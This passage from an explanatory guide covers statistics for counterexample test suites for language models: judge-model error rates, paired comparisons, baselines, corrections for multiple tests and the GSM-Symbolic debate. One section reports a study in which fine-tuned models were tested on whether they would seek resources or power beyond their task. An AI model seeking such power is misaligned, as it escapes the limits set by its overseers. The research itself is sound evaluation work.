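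Another error made the models look more robust than they were. One of Li and colleagues' edits changed the labels on answer options, but their scoring code built its own prompts without the new labels, so on two benchmarks the model always received the unedited question. An earlier check missed this because it looked at prompts from a different part of the program, where almost all the edits had worked. One of their repairs then introduced a bug that could make every difference between seeds and variants exactly zero, which they found only by inspecting individual scores. A simple precaution is to save the exact text the target receives, compare it with the seed, and report separately how many outputs the program couldn't read.

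Judge models can check answers that a program can't, but their flags are unreliable when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of the target's outputs are real failures, and a judge model catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 8% of the rest. Out of 10,000 outputs, the judge flags 90 of the 100 real failures and 792 of the 9,900 good outputs. Only about 10% of its 882 flags are correct, even though it classifies 92% of all outputs correctly.

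The general formula is

share of flags that are real = *sr* / (*sr* + *f*(1 − *r*)),

where *r* is the share of outputs that are real failures, *s* is the share of those that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. If 20% of the outputs were real failures, 74% of the same judge's flags would be real. Its flags therefore become less trustworthy as the target improves.

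If testers only need the failure rate, they can correct for the judge's errors without reading every flag. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a correction that dates from 1978. For failures, it is

estimated failure rate = (share flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the example, (0.0882 − 0.08) / (0.90 − 0.08) gives 1%, which is correct. But testers have to estimate *s* and *f* from outputs that people have labelled, and small errors can change the result a lot. If they put *f* at 7% instead of 8%, the result more than doubles to 2.2%, and if they put it at 9%, the result is negative. To estimate *f* to within one percentage point, they would need to label about 2,800 good outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because *s* − *f* is then small. The correction also produces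 only a rate, so it can't identify which failures are real.

There is a further danger when the judge makes different mistakes on seeds and variants. Let *e* be the share of outputs that the scorer wrongly marks as failures, minus the share that it wrongly passes. Then

apparent drop = true drop + *e* on the variants − *e* on the seeds.

If *e* is 1% on the seeds and 6% on the variants, the suite will show a five-point drop even when the target does equally well on both. This could easily happen with the notebook edit if the target explains why it ignored the extra price and the scorer misreads the explanation.

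Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found such a distortion in a study of six models. The models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that didn't exist, and then received different follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer flagged replies for unsupported claims. Overall, it agreed with a reference rater on 92% of 288 replies, but its rate of false flags ranged from 2.6% for one prompt to 33.3% for another. With only 48 replies per prompt, chance may account for much of that range.

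A comparison on 300 matched cases is stronger evidence. By the scorer's labels, a prompt that expressed certainty produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral one. By the reference rater's labels, the difference was only 2.3 points and could have been zero. The reference rater was also a language model, so this doesn't prove that the scorer was wrong, but it does show that a single overall accuracy figure is not enough reason to trust a comparison. Testers should check a scorer separately on the seeds and on each kind of variant.

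### The cost of checking, and what to sample

People can check simple questions quickly and cheaply. Two people who each spend a minute per variant need five hours in total to check the 150 variants in the pens suite. For *Adversarial GLUE*, crowd workers were paid between 40 cents and a dollar for a practice batch of 20 examples, and twice that rate for the real work. At those rates, five judgements on one variant cost less than a dollar.

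Expert checking takes far more work. The engineers who audited SWE-Bench Pro carried out 1,430 reviews, five for each of the 286 tasks. OpenAI doesn't say how long the reviews took, but if each took half an hour, they would add up to more than four months of full-time work for one person. Crowd workers are cheaper, but they can't always replace experts. Balepur and colleagues avoided them because an earlier study found that they disagreed with experts about question quality 25% of the time. Instead, one researcher labelled everything and a second labelled a random sample, including 50 items for each kind of writing error. This takes much less work than labelling everything twice and still gives a rough measure of agreement.

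When there are too many outputs to read, testers can read random samples of the flagged outputs and the passes, but they have to weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose a judge flags 300 of 2,000 variants. The testers read 100 of the flagged outputs and find 40 real failures. They also read 170 of the 1,700 passes and find two failures that the judge missed. They can then estimate 300 × 40/100 = 120 real failures among the flagged outputs and 1,700 × 2/170 = 20 among the passes, for a total of 140 and a failure rate of 7%. Pooling the two samples would instead give 42 out of 270, or 16%, because the testers read a much larger share of the flagged outputs than of the passes.

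A sample of difficult cases is useful for finding errors but not for measuring how common they are. In Crayton's study, 67% of the scorer's flags for the neutral prompt were correct in a sample of mostly difficult replies, compared with 96% in a balanced sample.

Testers who read only the failures can remove false ones but will never find the failures that the scorer missed. Yet the sample of passes is what they are most tempted to skip, because a pass can become a counterexample only if the scorer was wrong. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that automatic judges of agents that handle customers' transactions caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. If a judge that catches a fifth of failures flags 4% of outputs, and every flag is real, the true failure rate is about 20%. Checking the flags would turn up no errors, even though about 17 in every 100 passes would be missed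 failures.

Testers who read only the target's failures also inflate its score, because they remove the ambiguous variants it failed but keep the ones it passed by luck. Suppose 160 of 400 variants are ambiguous, and the target matches the key on half of these. On the 240 sound variants, it is right 192 times, or 80%. The testers will remove 80 of the ambiguous variants and keep the other 80, so they will report 272 right out of 320, or 85%. Rereading the target's failures on the variants but not on the seeds also skews the comparison between the two, because it corrects scoring errors on only one side.

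A small sample of passes can expose a very poor judge, but it can't rule out rare misses. The judge in the earlier example, which caught 90 of 100 real failures, passed 9,118 outputs. If the testers read 100 of these and found no failures, as many as 3% of the passed outputs could still be failures. That would be about 270, three times the 90 they had confirmed.

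## Comparing the target's outputs with baseline outputs

Suppose the testers have removed the invalid variants and kept 360 pairs. Each pair is a shop problem and the same problem with one irrelevant price added, like the notebooks at £5. The target gets 324 of the seeds right (90%) and 288 of the variants (80%). The ten-point drop is large, but it doesn't prove that the irrelevant prices caused it. The target might have lost some of those points if the testers had asked the same questions again or reworded them. The testers need more than one baseline to test these explanations.

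### What each baseline can show

| Baseline | What a comparison with it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The target's output on the seed | Whether the output changed when the question did | Whether chance, or any other edit, would have changed it too |
| Its repeated outputs on the unchanged seed | Whether the change is larger than its usual variation | Whether a harmless edit would have done the same |
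| Its output after a benign edit | Whether this edit matters more than a harmless one | Whether the new output is right |
| The reference answer | Whether the output is right | Whether the edit caused the error |
| Another model, or an earlier version | Whether the weakness is particular to this target | Whether either model is good enough |
| People | Whether the variant is harder or less clear for everyone | Why the target failed |

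Repeated runs matter because outputs vary even without an edit, as they did in the LLMorph tests. Some of this variation comes from the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, but some remains at temperature zero, where the model should always choose the most likely word. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran the same command twice on Llama 3.1 8B with 25,282 questions, and the score changed on 1.3% of them. Moving the model to different hardware changed 2.7%. Tiny rounding errors cause these changes, and they depend on the hardware and on the other requests the computer is processing. If the testers chose their seeds because the target got them right, they also need a fresh run on those seeds to avoid bias from regression to the mean.

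The reference answer is necessary because a changed answer isn't always a fault, as with the free fourth pack. An answer can also change while the score stays the same. For example, a target that outputs £9 for the pens question and £13 for the notebook version is wrong both times.

A second model can help explain a drop in the target's score. If the second model also loses ten points on the 360 pairs, the variants are probably harder than the seeds or share a flaw that the checkers missed.

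When the baseline is an earlier version of the target, the choice of version can change the result a lot. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on subtly harmful medical advice and tested whether it still refused harmful requests. The original model refused 87% of them and the retrained one 62%, a drop of 25 points. But a version that Kaplan had trained on correct medical advice refused only 79%. Against that baseline, the drop is 16 points. Kaplan uses it for the main comparisons because any further training can change a model's behaviour, so it plays the same part as a benign edit. (There were only 35 requests, so the gap between 87% and 79% could be chance.)

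The target and baseline also have to run with the same settings. Kaplan trained another version on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful, then asked it questions about whether it would seek more resources or power than its task needed. When the model could reason before answering, it gave the right kind of answer only 1 point less often than the baseline version. With reasoning switched off in both, the gap was 30 points.

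### Flips and drops

In the invented example, the testers now add a benign edit by rewording each of the 360 seeds without changing its meaning, and they run the target on the rewordings. Each row of the table compares the scores on two versions of the same problems.

| First version, second version | Both right | Only first right | Only second right | Both wrong | Flip rate | Drop in points (95% interval) |
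|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, variant | 279 | 45 | 9 | 27 | 15% | 10.0 (±3.9) |
| Seed, rewording | 299 | 25 | 18 | 18 | 12% | 1.9 (±3.6) |
| Rewording, variant | 268 | 49 | 20 | 23 | 19% | 8.1 (±4.4) |

Let *n* be the number of pairs, *b* the number in which only the first version is right, and *c* the number in which only the second is right. Then

flip rate = (*b* + *c*) / *n*

paired drop = (*b* − *c*) / *n*.

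The flip rate counts changes in both directions, while in the paired drop they cancel out. The drop's standard error, a measure of how far chance is likely to move it, is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

For seed and variant, this is √(54 − 36²/360) / 360, or 1.97 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% interval of ±3.9. If the testers treated the two scores as results from unrelated sets of questions, the interval would be ±5.2. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the precision gained from pairing "free", since it takes no extra runs.

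McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether the flips go one way more often than chance would explain. Its statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

For seed and variant, the statistic is 36²/54 = 24.0. If the edit had no effect on accuracy, flips in the two directions would be equally likely, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The 306 pairs whose score stayed the same don't affect it. When there are few flips, it is safer to calculate the probability exactly, treating each flip as a fair coin toss. Kübler and colleagues recommend this version, and count only losses because they are looking for damage. The chance of 45 or more heads in 54 tosses is less than one in a million.

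So the ten-point drop is real, but some of it may not be due to prices. Rewording alone lowered the score by 1.9 points, which could easily be chance (the statistic is 1.1). The model scored 8.1 points lower on the variants than on the rewordings (the statistic is 12.2), and this is the better estimate of the effect of an irrelevant price.

The flip rates barely show this result. The variants flipped 15% of the scores and the rewordings 12%, but 45 of the variants' 54 flips were losses, compared with 25 of the rewordings' 43. A formal test on the flip rates would not detect the effect either. Only the variant flipped the score on 40 seeds, and only the rewording did on 29. The flip rates therefore differ by 3.1 points, with an interval of ±4.5, which includes zero.

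Kübler and colleagues found the same thing in real data when they ran Llama 3.1 8B with less precise numbers, which makes a model cheaper to run. One way of doing this flipped 8.7% of the scores without lowering accuracy. Another flipped 9.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, which is far more than chance would explain with 25,282 questions.

Testers without an answer key can still calculate a flip rate by counting changed answers instead of changed scores, because frequent answer changes after harmless rewording are a problem in themselves.

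### Gender swaps and rewordings

A benign edit can also overturn a conclusion. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, leaving out any for which the patient's gender was medically relevant. When they swapped the gendered words, changing "he" to "she", for example, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters changed its answers to 14.9% of the questions.

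Rewording one sentence without changing the gender altered 14.1% of the model's answers, so the changes that followed the gender edit may not reflect gender bias. If the two edits had the same effect, a gap as large as the one observed between them would still turn up about 27% of the time. Most of the model's apparent sensitivity to gender was probably sensitivity to any change in the text.

A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording. This difference is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.038), so the larger model may be slightly sensitive to gender. Still, someone who saw only the 7.4% would greatly overestimate the effect.

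The rewording has to change about as much text as the edit. Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 100 descriptions of patients and asked whether each patient could manage at home. Rewording 5% of the tokens, which are words or parts of words, flipped 6% of the answers. Rewording 60% flipped 14%. A light rewording would therefore make a heavy edit look harmful, and a heavy rewording could hide the effect of a light edit. Their procedure for matching the two is:

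1. Count the tokens that the edit inserts, deletes or replaces, and divide by the number of tokens in the seed.
2. Ask a language model to reword the seed, keeping its meaning and changing the same share of tokens.
3. Measure the result. If it is more than half a percentage point off, tell the model and let it try again, up to 50 times.
4. If no attempt is close enough, keep the nearest one that doesn't change too much.

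One gender swap changed a single token out of 58, and the matched rewording replaced "somewhat" with "fairly". The procedure worked for 98% of the gender edits tested on the patient descriptions. It worked much less well for edits that changed over 20% of the tokens. Only 43 of those 196 rewordings were close enough in size, and the other 153 changed too little, so the comparison tends to exaggerate the effect of these larger edits.

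### Changes too small to flip an answer

A flip rate misses any change in the target's confidence that leaves its answer the same. If testers can see the probability the target gives to each possible answer, they can measure these smaller changes with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). Let *P* be the target's probabilities on the seed, *Q* its probabilities on the variant, and *M* the average of the two. Then

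JSD = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*),

where each sum runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two sets have no answer in common.

Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "yes" on a yes/no question from 95% to 85%. The answer is still "yes", and the JSD is 0.021. If the edit instead lowers the probability from 55% to 45%, the answer flips, but the JSD is only 0.007. A flip rate counts only the second change, although the first has the larger JSD.

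To compare an edit with a rewording, Yang and colleagues calculate the divergence between each seed and its edited version, then subtract the divergence between the seed and its rewording. They use a paired *t*-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. The test divides the average by its standard error. If the average over 360 seeds is 0.010 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.06, the standard error is 0.06/√360 = 0.0032, and *t* is about 3.2. With this many seeds, a *t* above 1.65 passes the usual 5% threshold in a one-sided test.

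A flip rate is a single number for the whole suite, so Yang and colleagues test it with a bootstrap. For the shop problems, a program would draw at random 360 times from the 360 seeds, putting each seed back after drawing it, so some would appear more than once and others not at all. Each draw would include both the seed's variant and its rewording. The program would then subtract the rewordings' flip rate from the variants' flip rate, and repeat the whole process 1,000 times. In the invented example, about 9% of the repeats would show no excess of flips for the variants, so the excess would not be significant at the 5% level.

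### The MedPerturb re-analysis

MedPerturb is a set of patient descriptions with edits to gender and writing style. Its 2025 paper reported that these edits affected language models more than they affected human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated part of the study with matched rewordings. They used 100 descriptions, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and four edits: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain words such as "maybe", and adding colourful language such as "really". For each description, the models answered three yes/no questions about managing at home, visiting a clinic, and needing tests or a specialist.

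With five measures of change, this made 120 tests against the rewordings. Only five were significant, all for colourful language with the smaller model. They amount to two effects measured in several ways, one on the question about managing at home and one on the question about visiting a clinic. On the question about managing at home, the share of answers that flipped was 17 percentage points higher with colourful language than with the matched rewording. Neither gender edit had a significant effect in any test.

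The result depended heavily on the baseline. When Yang and colleagues compared the edits with repeated runs of the unchanged descriptions, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed a significant effect. Twelve of those 14 could not be distinguished from the rewordings, though the two comparisons used different statistics, which may explain part of the difference. They also tried a fixed benign edit, adding "A family member came with me to the appointment" at the start. Several effects of uncertain and colourful language looked significant against this baseline, but those edits often changed more than half of the text, so one short sentence was too weak a control.

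The re-analysis seriously weakens the claim that these models respond specifically to gender, but it doesn't show that gender has no effect. With only 100 descriptions, a small effect could easily go unnoticed. If an edit and its rewording had different effects on ten descriptions, for example, all ten differences would have to go in the same direction for an exact test to meet the study's strict threshold of about 0.004. The divergence measures can detect smaller effects. Yang and colleagues also point out that a rewording may subtly change a medical description, which would make the baseline too high and hide real effects.

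One test checked whether the method could detect a large effect by swapping the patient's gender and asking, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed 87% of its answers and the larger one 96%, while the matched rewordings changed almost none.

The comparison with human experts needs the same control. A doctor might also decide differently after reading a reworded description. Yang and colleagues reran only the language models, so we don't know how much rewording alone would change the doctors' answers.

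### Testing for a direction

If testers expect an edit to push answers one way, they should test for that direction. Yang and colleagues did this with short biographies of professors and nurses from the Bias-in-Bios dataset. Two Qwen3 models classified each person as one or the other. Gender swaps flipped answers less than one percentage point more often than matched rewordings did, which seems negligible.

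The probabilities gave a clearer result. Yang and colleagues used log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of "professor". For each biography, they subtracted the log-odds on the rewording from the log-odds on the gender-swapped version. They reversed the sign for female-to-male swaps, then averaged the differences. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 38%. The models' probabilities were usually so far from 50% that a shift of this size rarely changed the answer, but with 4,472 biographies it was far too consistent to be chance.

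A test that ignores direction can miss such a bias. Yang and colleagues also re-examined DiscrimEval, a test of bias in 70 yes/no decisions about people. Changing the person from white to Black raised Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds of "yes" by 1.0 on average. Yet neither this change nor any of 13 others to race, gender or age had a significantly larger effect than a matched rewording. The measures they used count only the size of a change. A rewording that raises the log-odds in half of the decisions and lowers them in the other half could have the same average divergence as an edit that nearly always raises them, so the result doesn't rule out a consistent bias. A signed comparison like the one for the biographies would have been more informative.

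### Several variants and many edit types

The calculations for the 360 pairs assume 360 different seeds. If the testers had made three variants of each of 120 seeds, they would have less information, because variants of the same seed tend to succeed or fail together. They also share one seed result, so a lucky run on the seed affects three pairs at once. The usual remedy is a *clustered* standard error:

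(1/*n*) √(Σ *D*²).

Here *D* is the total for one seed, which the testers get by subtracting the average drop from each pair's drop (1, 0 or −1) and adding up the results. The sum in the formula runs over the seeds. The adjustment can be large. Miller reports that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions per passage.

For planning, there is a simpler formula. If each seed has *m* variants and the correlation between their drops is *r*, the ordinary standard error grows by a factor of

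√(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

With three variants per seed and a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the interval around the ten-point drop would widen from ±3.9 to ±5.5. If the variants of a seed always gave the same result, it would widen to ±6.7. A bootstrap can make the same adjustment by resampling whole seeds with all their variants. Kaplan did this with six wordings of each question, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, has a function for it.

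Testers interested in one seed can instead make many variants of it. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) uses up to 1,000 variants of a single sentence to estimate the probability that a model keeps the label it gave the original. This measures how stable the label is across variants of that sentence, not whether the label is right.

Testing many edit types makes a false alarm more likely, just as repeated attempts on one seed do. With 12 harmless edits and independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Yang and colleagues used it within each group of 12, which gave the threshold of 0.004. Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/*k*, where *k* is the number of tests, the next smallest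 with 0.05/(*k* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Suppose the three edits in the pens policy have p-values of 0.010, 0.020 and 0.040. Only the first passes Bonferroni's threshold of 0.017, but all three pass Holm's thresholds.

Another option is the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. It suits a search for edits that deserve a closer look. Whichever method they use, the testers have to count every comparison they made, including the ones they don't plan to report, so *evalci* applies its corrections to all the comparisons.

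If the testers only want to know whether the edits do any harm, they can add up *b* and *c* over all the edit types and run one McNemar test. Kübler and colleagues found that pooling works best when the damage is spread across the tests. When only one test is affected, it is better to take the largest standardized drop and simulate how large it would get by chance. Their simulation assumes that the tests are independent, so it would need adjusting for a suite that applies several edits to the same seeds. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives similar methods for comparing more than two models on the same questions.

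### Temperature and repeated runs

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to make the target give nearly the same answer every time, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. A lower temperature can turn small differences into large ones. Suppose a target answering with a single letter is right 55% of the time on a seed and 45% of the time on its variant. At temperature zero, it will nearly always be right on the seed and wrong on the variant. The edit lowered the target's probability of answering correctly by only ten points, but the pair looks like a clean counterexample. If people will use the model at temperature zero, the failure is real, but it still shows little about how much the edit affected the model.

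A lower temperature may not make the overall score more precise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separates noise from a model's varying answers from noise due to the choice of questions. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, varying answers caused most of the noise at a temperature of 0.8, and the choice of questions caused most of it at 0.2. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures. Testers can average out varying answers by running each question several times, but they need more questions to reduce the noise from question choice.

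Keeping the normal temperature and averaging several runs is therefore better. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly across questions from 0 to 100%. Two runs per question then cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four cut it by half, and the five in the pens policy would cut it by 53%. More runs could cut it by at most 67%, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

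Averaging adds to the gain from pairing. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points before an unpaired comparison of single runs is significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and adding averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

### Free-text outputs

If the target has to explain a price to a customer, its replies to the seed and the variant will almost never match word for word, so comparing the texts directly would count nearly every pair as a flip. The testers have to turn each reply into a score first.

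One way to compare the outputs is to sort them into a few categories. Kaplan asked models about options that would expand their own resources or power. A classifier recorded whether each reply sought the extra resource, declined it or hedged, and only declining counted as correct. Another evaluator might reasonably accept a hedge, so the guidance policy should specify whether hedging counts as correct.

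Sorting replies into categories can miss partial changes. A reply about the pens may give the right total of £8 but add a confusing sentence about notebooks. To catch such changes, testers can write a rubric that defines each score and have a person or a judge model apply it. Kaplan used a second judge model to rate the replies from 1 to 7. Testers should show the judge one reply at a time, without indicating whether it came from a seed or a variant.

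McNemar's test needs right-or-wrong scores, so for ratings Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test. The program calculates the average difference between the seed's rating and the variant's. Then it swaps the two ratings in each pair independently with 50% probability, recalculates the average, and repeats this thousands of times. If only 1% of these shuffles give a drop at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01. Turning the ratings into passes and failures would allow McNemar's test but discard information.

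Random errors by the scorer may matter less than expected. When Kaplan's classifier scored 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label to 98.5% of them. Most of the noise came from variation in the models, so adding questions would have improved precision more than improving the classifier. But adding questions can't correct for a scorer that makes different mistakes on seeds and variants.

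### When no drop or no failure appears

"No significant difference" can mean that an edit is harmless or that the suite is too small. To tell these apart, Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval, which shows how large a change the test could have missed. In the invented example, rewording lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, and the 90% interval runs from a gain of 1.0 to a loss of 4.9. The testers can say that rewording probably changes accuracy by less than five points, but not that it has no effect.

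They can also work out beforehand how many pairs they need. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop of *δ* at the 5% level, they need roughly

*n* ≈ 7.8 × flip rate / *δ*².

With a flip rate of 15%, detecting a five-point drop takes about 470 pairs, and detecting a three-point drop takes about 1,300. The formula assumes one variant per seed and a single run of each.

Sometimes the target passes every variant. If the failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in 300 trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when

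*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but they can't claim it is zero. When no trial fails, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so getting it down to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials.

The bound holds only if the trials are independent, and they often aren't. If the 300 trials are 60 variants run five times each, and the target always does the same thing on a given variant, they count as only 60 trials and the bound is about 5%. The bound also applies only to the kind of variant the testers sampled.

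## What counterexample suites have shown about models

In October 2024, researchers at Apple reported that changing the names and numbers in school maths problems lowered the scores of nearly every language model they tested. They suspected that the models were imitating solutions from their training data and could not really reason. Other researchers have since disputed this, mostly over what caused the drop. A drop too large to be chance can have at least six causes, and testing for each one requires a different comparison.

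| Explanation | What the target might do with the pens question | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | It answers £8 after the price of a pack has changed to £3. | An equally hard problem that doesn't resemble a published one |
| Sensitivity to form | It fails when the same question has a different layout. | An edit that changes only the form |
| Distraction | It adds the £5 notebooks to the bill. | An added sentence that people agree is irrelevant |
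| Acceptance of a wrong premise | Told that 12 pens make five packs, it answers £10. | The same question with the correct statement |
| Added difficulty | It slips on a question with two discounts. | Unfamiliar questions that need the same steps |
| Refusal | It declines to answer. | A separate count of refusals |

Several of these can act at once, and most studies can rule out only one or two.

### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

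In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 test questions in GSM8K, a popular set of over 8,000 school maths problems. They drew 50 variants from each template, 5,000 in all. They read ten variants of every template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. They also made versions with extra clauses that lengthened the calculation, and others with an extra clause that should not have changed the answer. Here are the percentages of right answers for six of their 25 models.

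| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

Changing the names and numbers lowered the scores of 22 of the 25 models, usually by less than ten points. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers. Some entries in the full table look like copying errors. Two versions of Llama 3 8B scored 61% and 74% on the originals, but their scores and standard deviations on the variants are identical.

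Mirzadeh and colleagues also stressed how much the scores varied. They grouped the 5,000 variants into 50 sets of 100, and Gemma 2 9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. Chance alone could produce a gap that large. If a model had a 79% chance of getting each question right, its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Gemma's was only 3.0, and even that would typically put the best and worst of 50 sets about 13 points apart. The variation shows that Gemma solved some versions of a problem and failed others, as we would expect from a model that gets a fifth of its answers wrong.

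The statistical significance of the drop is disputed. Phi-3.5-mini scored 88% on the original questions and averaged 82.1% over the 50 sets, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the 50 scores could come from a model whose true accuracy was 88%. The test statistic is 5.9 / (3.4/√50), or about 12, far above the usual threshold of 1.96. But the 88% comes from only 100 questions and has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that the test should allow for chance in both sets of questions. Doing so reduces the statistic to about 1.8, just below the threshold.

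In a revised version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant on these assumptions, though they don't think extensive testing adds much to their main point. Their claim was about reasoning in general, so the choice of questions matters, although 88% would be exact for a claim about only these 100 questions.

The critics' test has a fault too, because it ignores the pairing between each seed and its variants. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, used the pairing when they reran 20 of the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For each model they fitted

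ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bV* + *u*.

Here *p* is the chance of a right answer, *V* is 0 for a seed and 1 for a variant, and *u* measures how easy the template is. A negative *b* means the model does worse on variants than on seeds from the same template. They refitted the equation up to 2,000 times on random resamples of the templates. Performance differed significantly between seeds and variants for 8 of the 20 models, including Phi-3.5-mini. With 20 tests at the 5% level, we would expect about one false alarm, so some of the eight changes are probably real.

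The other twelve may have changed too. With a flip rate of 15% and one variant per seed, a test with 100 seeds would reliably detect only drops of about 11 points or more. Fifty variants per seed help only to a limited extent, because each template still has only one original to compare them with.

Długosz and colleagues then found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers did not increase significantly, but they had counted digits in the answers. Długosz and colleagues looked at the questions instead, adding up log₁₀ *n* for every whole number *n* written in digits. The pens question contains 2 and 12 and scores 1.4, while a version with 60 pens at £9 a pack scores 2.7. When they added this measure to the equation, the effect of being a variant was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Part of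 the drop therefore came from the models' trouble with larger numbers. All 25 models in the original study faced the same larger numbers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

To narrow down the causes, Długosz and colleagues changed the format of the eight worked examples in the prompt. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it could write a short program and leave the calculation to a computer, which suggests that its weakness was arithmetic. Gemma 2B's drop disappeared when the examples listed the given quantities under a heading, so it may have been losing track of what each number referred to. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B dropped only with the original examples and had little or no trouble with large numbers. The researchers could find no explanation for these two models' drops except patterns learnt in training.

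These diagnoses are tentative. An effect that is significant with one prompt but not another may be nearly the same size in both. Długosz and colleagues acknowledge that a drop that vanishes with a new prompt may also come from sensitivity to format. Recall is the best explanation for only two of the 20 models, and all 20 are old and have fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the results don't support a general conclusion about language models.

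### The irrelevant clause

The largest drops in accuracy in *GSM-Symbolic* came from adding clauses that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

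Two further experiments help to explain this. In the first, the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause. The stronger models still did about as badly with the right steps in front of them, so their failures can't have come from not knowing the method. In the second, the eight examples came from other questions, and each showed how to ignore an irrelevant clause. Llama 3 8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. This is good evidence that the irrelevant clauses distracted these two small models, because a model that had only misunderstood what the questioner wanted should have learnt it from the examples.

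Another possible explanation for stronger models' lower accuracy is that the added clauses were ambiguous. The forum post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reports a rerun from March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple never released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, which yielded 945 usable results. The models lost about as much accuracy on these as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then audited the clauses and judged only 117 (12.4%) to be truly irrelevant. On those, accuracy fell by zero to two percentage points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

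For example, the audit rejected a clause saying that three of a player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, because someone adding up the player's points might reasonably use it. It accepted a clause offering a 15% discount on purchases of 50 or more when the customer was buying fewer.

The post's results suggest that the original test may have exaggerated the weakness of the best models from the start. The post concludes that the original observations "no longer describe the current frontier", but the GPT-4o it tested was the version current when the paper appeared, so the model had not improved in the meantime. If careful questions remove GPT-4o's drop in 2026, they would probably have removed it in 2024 as well.

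This conclusion depends on the audit. GPT-5.5 is itself a language model, so it may tend to call a clause ambiguous when the clause is the kind that misleads language models. If so, the audit would have removed the real counterexamples along with the faulty ones. The other auditor, Opus, kept 36% of the clauses, and the two agreed only weakly (chance-corrected agreement of 0.32), although the drops vanished under either auditor. The 117 questions are also too few to reliably detect a loss of about four points, though they are enough to detect a loss of 30. The best check would be to have people answer the questions without seeing the answer key. If nearly all of them give 190 for the kiwis, a model that answers 185 has been distracted, even if its explanation sounds reasonable.

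The results for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in Golsefid's graded suite also suggest that stronger models cope with irrelevant facts.

### Remembered methods and harder problems

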